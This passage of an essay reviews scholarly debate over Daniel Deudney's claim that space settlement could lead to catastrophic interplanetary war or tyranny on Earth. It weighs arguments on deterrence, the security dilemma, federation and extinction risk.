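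Crawford and Baxter (2015) defended this broader claim in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, five years before *Dark Skies* appeared. They asked whether settlers could fight a war of independence like the American one, and argued that interplanetary societies would control so much energy that any war between them would threaten the human species. Crawford holds this view even though he favours settlement.

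Fast spacecraft are the clearest case. Roy suggests that a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would be a "planet killer". A 100-tonne ship at that speed would have about 11,000 megatons of energy, close to the figure for all nuclear weapons since 1945 but only about a nine-thousandth of the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Roy therefore overstates the damage, but is right that letting anyone fly such a ship without supervision would be dangerous. At full speed it would cross the average distance between Mars and the Earth in about two hours, leaving little time for defence. However, accelerating it would take at least as much energy as it released, or nearly a month of humanity's present energy consumption, whereas an asteroid already has its energy and needs only a change of course.

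Lockley (2015) argues in *Deliberate Destruction of Planets and Biospheres* that an attacker could wreck a planet without supplying all the energy needed, if a smaller intervention can upset its climate or living systems. The total energy a society controls is therefore an incomplete measure of the harm it can do.

Founders Pledge thinks directed energy, such as powerful lasers, would be a far better weapon than asteroids, because it travels at the speed of light and can be used repeatedly. Skran replies that beams spread too much over interplanetary distances. He is right about any laser of familiar size, since even with perfect optics, a near-infrared beam from a ten-metre mirror would be about 55 km across after travelling the average distance from Mars to the Earth. A much larger mirror would concentrate the beam better, but Skran expects others would see such a weapon being built and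 could attack it first. Spreading would be a much smaller problem over shorter distances, such as between settlements orbiting the same planet.

Skran also thinks space makes nuclear weapons less deadly. There is no air to carry a blast wave and no wind to spread fallout, and habitats would already have heavy shielding against natural radiation. But a 1980 study from the Space Studies Institute, which promotes research on space settlement, found that a bomb's radiation is lethal at a greater range in space than on Earth, because no air absorbs it. Shielding a settlement or burying it could compensate for this, but a settlement under a thin dome would have little protection from radiation or a large puncture.

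Skran's best objection is that attacks between planets would be slow. He says a missile from Mars to Saturn would take months, whereas nuclear destruction on the Earth today is about 20 minutes away. By Deudney's measure, violence interdependence between the Earth and Mars might therefore be only strong, and anarchy between them tolerable, until ships became much faster. Deudney's case against anarchy would apply more clearly to settlements around the Earth, which could strike the planet within hours or days.

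The Earth would still be an unusually exposed target. It cannot manoeuvre, and Skran grants that its single connected biosphere will always make it more vulnerable to biological attack than thousands of separate settlements. An asteroid strike on the Earth could kill most of humanity as long as most people live there, although self-sufficient settlements would probably survive.

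## Whether the worlds would fight, and whether a common government could prevent it

### Reasons to fight

Britain and France could each ruin the other with nuclear weapons, but nobody expects them to. Deudney therefore has to explain why worlds that could destroy each other would do so.

Part of Deudney's explanation is that frontiers tend to be violent. Globus, who summarises the argument in The Space Review, adds that the violence draws in the powers behind the settlers. Mars has no native peoples to conquer, and Fenwick notes that Deudney does not claim otherwise. Deudney's point from colonial history is that rival groups of colonisers also fought each other for access to new land. Skran replies that frontier wars on Earth often came from expanding powers crushing native civilisations, which cannot happen in space. But this reply does not address wars between colonisers, such as the one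 between Britain and France that began in the Ohio Valley in 1754 and spread to several continents.

Deudney also expects power to shift constantly between worlds, and a declining world may prefer to fight now rather than later, when it is weaker. If the worlds are highly vulnerable, whoever strikes first may hope to escape retaliation. Peoples who have lived apart for centuries, perhaps becoming different species, may have little sympathy for each other to restrain them from war.

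Globus answers that space has so much energy and material that wars over resources will tend to become obsolete. This is plausible for sunlight and metals, but some good locations will still be scarce. Skran gives the example of slots in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the Earth, though he thinks the rules for sharing them could extend to the Moon and Mars. Many wars also have other causes. Globus cites the First World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a war can start by accident. He means it as a warning about staying on Earth, but it applies equally to a settled solar system.

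Globus also expects people in fragile habitats to avoid pointless provocation, and most of the time they probably would. But fragility makes a surprise attack more effective, so it encourages caution only if the attacker expects retaliation.

Skran thinks Earth will eventually hold such a small share of humanity that nobody will have a reason to attack it, just as China has no reason to attack Luxembourg. This is reassuring about the distant future, but the settlements would first have to overtake Earth, and Deudney's worry about shifting power applies most strongly during that period.

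Even a hostile world might not want to destroy a whole planet. In *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (an SSSB is a "small solar system body", such as an asteroid), Founders Pledge argues that the danger depends on "mundicidal intent", the desire to destroy a world. It considers it equally plausible that the Earth will remain politically divided and that enemies will target only some of its groups. Such enemies may also want to keep the planet's resources for themselves. Founders Pledge concedes that space settlement may make mundicidal intent more likely.

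This is a good reason to doubt that settlers would set out to exterminate everyone on Earth, but it is less reassuring about escalation. The American and Soviet governments did not want to kill Brazilians, but a full nuclear exchange might still have starved many of them.

### Deterrence and distrust

Skran relies partly on deterrence. Everybody would know where the settlements were, so a victim could retaliate. An attack would also take months, which would leave time to prepare. An attacker who wanted to avoid retaliation would have to destroy every hostile settlement at about the same time. Skran grants that this is possible against a couple of settlements, but thinks it "strains credulity" against thousands spread across the solar system.

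Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, is more pessimistic about deterrence. Torres set out an argument parallel to Deudney's in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and in a popular article for Nautilus, and says in the latter that Deudney's forthcoming book inspired it. The argument uses what political scientists call the *security dilemma*. Two worlds may both want peace, but neither can be sure of the other. If one builds defences, the other cannot tell whether these are part of a plan to attack, so it arms too. This seems to confirm the first world's fears and makes war more likely, although neither wanted it.

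Torres thinks deterrence would fail to stop this spiral for two reasons. With billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to punish. New weapons also tend to appear before defences against them, and a world could be annihilated during a short period of vulnerability. A peaceful world might then strike first for fear of a later attack. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

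The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings who have left biological evolution behind should be more peaceful. This doesn't answer the security dilemma, which can arise between powers with no aggressive intentions.

His other, better objection is that Torres treats settlement of the solar system, nearby stars and distant galaxies as if they were alike. Deterrence might be hopeless in a galaxy with billions of unknown suspects. But in a solar system with a few dozen powers, all watching the sky for asteroids, a victim could probably trace a missile attack, though perhaps not a biological one.

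Ćirković calls it "unsupported" to suggest that colonizing Mars would lead to deadly conflict any more than staying on Earth would. That seems right for a single colony, but Deudney's argument is about a later stage, with many independent and heavily equipped worlds. Nobody has evidence about how those worlds would behave.

### Why the Earth might unite under a tyranny

If deterrence is unreliable, the worlds need a common government. Deudney thinks one would be nearly impossible to create, and his 2016 interview suggests why. He said that states have usually formed either because one group conquered the others or because several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons have blocked the first route on Earth, since they make it much easier to destroy an opponent than to conquer one. Humanity cannot take the second because it has no outside enemy.

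The same reasoning applies to a settled solar system, where no world could safely conquer the rest and, unless hostile aliens appeared, the worlds would have no common enemy. But Earth itself would face threats from other worlds, which Deudney expects would make the "Earthians" unite and build massive weapons systems in nearby space. He expects the resulting government to be hierarchical because it would concentrate military power.

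Deudney opposes only some forms of world government. Milligan says that Deudney rejects it as authoritarian, but Crawford quotes a 2018 article in which Deudney argues that nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics "almost certainly require" a substantial version of it. A world government without rivals in space differs from the kind he opposes because it would have no outside enemy to arm against.

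The idea that danger erodes liberty is old. Crawford quotes Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, who warned that people under constant threat become "willing to run the risk of being less free". Globus doubts that this explains tyranny. He argues that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and other totalitarian states faced no greater threats than Britain, France or Switzerland. He also points to the two Koreas, which had similar people and circumstances but ended up with opposite kinds of government.

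Korea shows that an outside threat does not determine the form of government. But military rulers governed South Korea for most of the time from 1961 to 1987, and they used the threat from the North to justify repression. So the case is compatible with Deudney's weaker claim that threats push governments towards tyranny.

Deudney also fears that one power could rule the Earth by controlling the space around it. Skran thinks this could happen only if the other powers stood aside. So he thinks the greatest danger is that most governments follow Deudney's advice and one, perhaps China, does not.

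Preventing settlement could require coercion too. Fenwick criticises Deudney for saying too little about the "coercive apparatus" needed to keep everyone on Earth, and notes that fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme oppression. Ćirković makes a similar charge against Torres. Enforcing a ban on settlement would probably take less force than defending a planet, because large rockets are hard to hide. But the ban would have to bind every country that could build them, possibly for centuries.

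### Crawford's interplanetary federation

Crawford agrees with Deudney that expansion under anarchy is too dangerous. He proposes a federation in which members run their own affairs and a shared government handles only what they cannot manage separately.

Crawford's model is the United States. Hamilton feared that the American states would fight over the unsettled land to their west, which he called "an ample theatre for hostile pretensions". Instead, new territories joined the existing union as states. The union grew from 13 members to 50, and its constitution guaranteed each of them a republican government. Crawford argues that a federation could expand across the solar system in the same way, since Hawaii might as well be a colony on Mars as far as the federal institutions are concerned.

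The federation's members could be individual colonies, or whole planets that each have their own federation of colonies. Crawford wants every colony to belong from the time it is founded. The Earth would then have no independent powers to arm against, so it would face less pressure towards tyranny. The federation would also guarantee settlers rights that a local administrator would find hard to overturn.

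Crawford expects such a government to develop gradually. The United Nations could first take a larger role in space, perhaps through its disused Trusteeship Council, and set up a world space agency. A federal government for the Earth might follow and later extend into space. He thinks this could take about as long as the early settlement of space, so the two could develop together.

### Distance, enforcement and secession

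Torres doubts that any government could work across space, because a police force that arrives weeks late is useless. In the Nautilus article, Torres gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light-years away. A message sent there in 2018 would arrive in 2038, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive around 2098.

The distances within the solar system are far smaller. Crawford measures effective distance by how long a message takes to arrive. Even Pluto is only hours away by that measure, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. Crawford concludes that if a federation could work then, distance would not prevent one from working across the solar system.

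This shows that the worlds could hold debates, elections and trials together, but not that they could enforce the results. In 1794, George Washington sent about 13,000 militiamen against tax rebels in western Pennsylvania, and they arrived within about three months of his first order. With present rockets, a journey to Mars takes six to nine months, about as long as the voyage from Britain to Australia took in the 1780s, and good launch dates come only every 26 months. Faster ships would make enforcement easier but would also shorten the warning of an attack.

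Deudney supports his pessimism with the failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds this analogy "rather forced", but it seems more relevant than he allows. After the telegraph reached Australia in 1872, London could exchange messages with it in about a day, yet a movement to give the colonies seats in a common imperial parliament still collapsed in the 1890s. Fast communication was not enough to make distant, self-governing societies want a shared government. But the failure did not lead to war between them, which fits the mostly peaceful record that McCluskey describes.

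The American union suffered a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Crawford answers, following the scholar Ira Straus, that no constitution acceptable to all 13 states in 1787 could have prevented it, and that without a union the states would probably have fought many more wars. This is a good defence of federation as a way to reduce the number of wars, but it is less comforting if a single war could ruin a planet. The union's growth also helped cause the war, because each new state threatened to upset the balance between states with and without slavery. A federation of worlds could face similar quarrels whenever it admitted a member.

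A federation also needs some loyalty to the whole. Crawford acknowledges an objection from Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, that Americans already felt they were one community before they formed a state. Crawford hopes that seeing the Earth from space will give humans a similar feeling, and Deudney also counts this as a benefit of space activity. But Deudney describes the feeling as "a kind of Earth nationalism". It might unite people on Earth while doing little to include people born on Mars, and could even make them seem more foreign.

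Crawford argues more broadly that humanity must overcome anarchy on Earth anyway, because nuclear weapons and other global dangers already threaten it, and that if it succeeds, it can do the same in space. Deudney's reply that Earth is the easier case still applies, so success here would not guarantee success elsewhere. But success here would make Crawford's proposal much more credible, since a working world government could decide the terms on which colonies were founded. Crawford has no comparable remedy if rival nations establish colonies before such a government exists.

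### Whether a war would kill everyone

Globus compares futures with and without space settlement, and criticizes Deudney for not doing so. He admits that nobody can say whether settlement would make war more or less likely, but argues that it would make humanity more likely to survive one. A nuclear war could end humanity if everyone lived on Earth, whereas a war in a widely settled solar system would probably reach only a small fraction of people, and the survivors could repopulate the Earth.

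This argument is strong for a mature civilisation with thousands of self-sufficient settlements. But Skran himself expects the survival benefit to take centuries, and the settlers might acquire weapons that endanger humanity much sooner.

A simple illustration shows how much the timing matters. (The figures are invented.) Suppose an Earth-bound humanity has a 1% risk of extinction per century. Settlement raises the risk to 3% for three centuries, then lowers it to 0.1%. The chance of surviving $t$ centuries is $0.99^t$ without settlement and, once the three dangerous centuries are over,

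$$0.97^3 \times 0.999^{t-3}$$

with it. Staying on Earth is still slightly safer after nine centuries, but settlement is safer after ten. After fifty, the chance of survival is about 87% with settlement and 61% without. If the risk never fell below 3%, however, settlement would never become the safer choice.

Skran argues for hurrying into space with a table of possibilities. If disaster comes very soon, humanity dies whether or not it hurries, and if disaster is very far off, humanity survives either way. In between, humanity survives only if it hurries, so on this reasoning hurrying can never do harm. But Skran leaves out the possibility that settlement causes the disaster, and so assumes that Deudney is wrong.

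Milligan argues that the risk could fall, because the technology for aiming asteroids would also help people deflect them. Humanity might then face a temporary "bottleneck of risk" instead of permanent danger. Deudney could reply that an open frontier keeps producing new powers and new weapons, so humanity may face a series of bottlenecks.

Milligan also objects that Deudney treats space as a "special domain", one that tends towards utopia or catastrophe. Milligan prefers to see it as a "normal domain", where expansion would bring some benefits and some harms. He also sees no obviously safer alternative to expansion, given the dangers Earth already faces. His objection applies better to Deudney's forecast of extinction than to his reasoning about war, much of which assumes that anarchy in space would work as it does on Earth. Advocates of expansion who expect that anarchy to be peaceful also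 treat space as special.

In *The nutshell kings* (2022), Ćirković argues, against Torres and other sceptics, that it is hypocritical to worry about wars in the distant future when humans can already destroy their only habitat. He says this threat will remain as long as humanity has only one habitat. Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons are an urgent problem, but the two disagree about whether more habitats would reduce the danger or create more powers capable of causing it.

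*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* offers Deudney some support. It argues that splitting a civilisation between stars is riskier than leaving it exposed to a single astronomical disaster, because astronomers can predict such disasters but nobody can predict how separated societies will develop. After a few million years, the settlers' descendants might return and wipe out the descendants of those who stayed. But an unpredictable danger is not necessarily a large one. The argument also concerns settling around other stars, and the same paper lists dividing the population among many separate places as an advantage of space habitats within the solar system.

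Deudney thinks humanity's future may be hinted at in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old galaxy. He suggests that aliens either expanded into space and destroyed themselves or recognised the danger and stayed at home. Fenwick objects that wars usually leave winners, whom we should still be able to see. Deudney's explanation would require nearly every expanding civilisation to destroy itself completely, or its survivors to give up expanding. We would also expect to see no aliens if intelligent life were extremely rare, so the lack of any sign of them is weak evidence about whether wars between worlds leave survivors.
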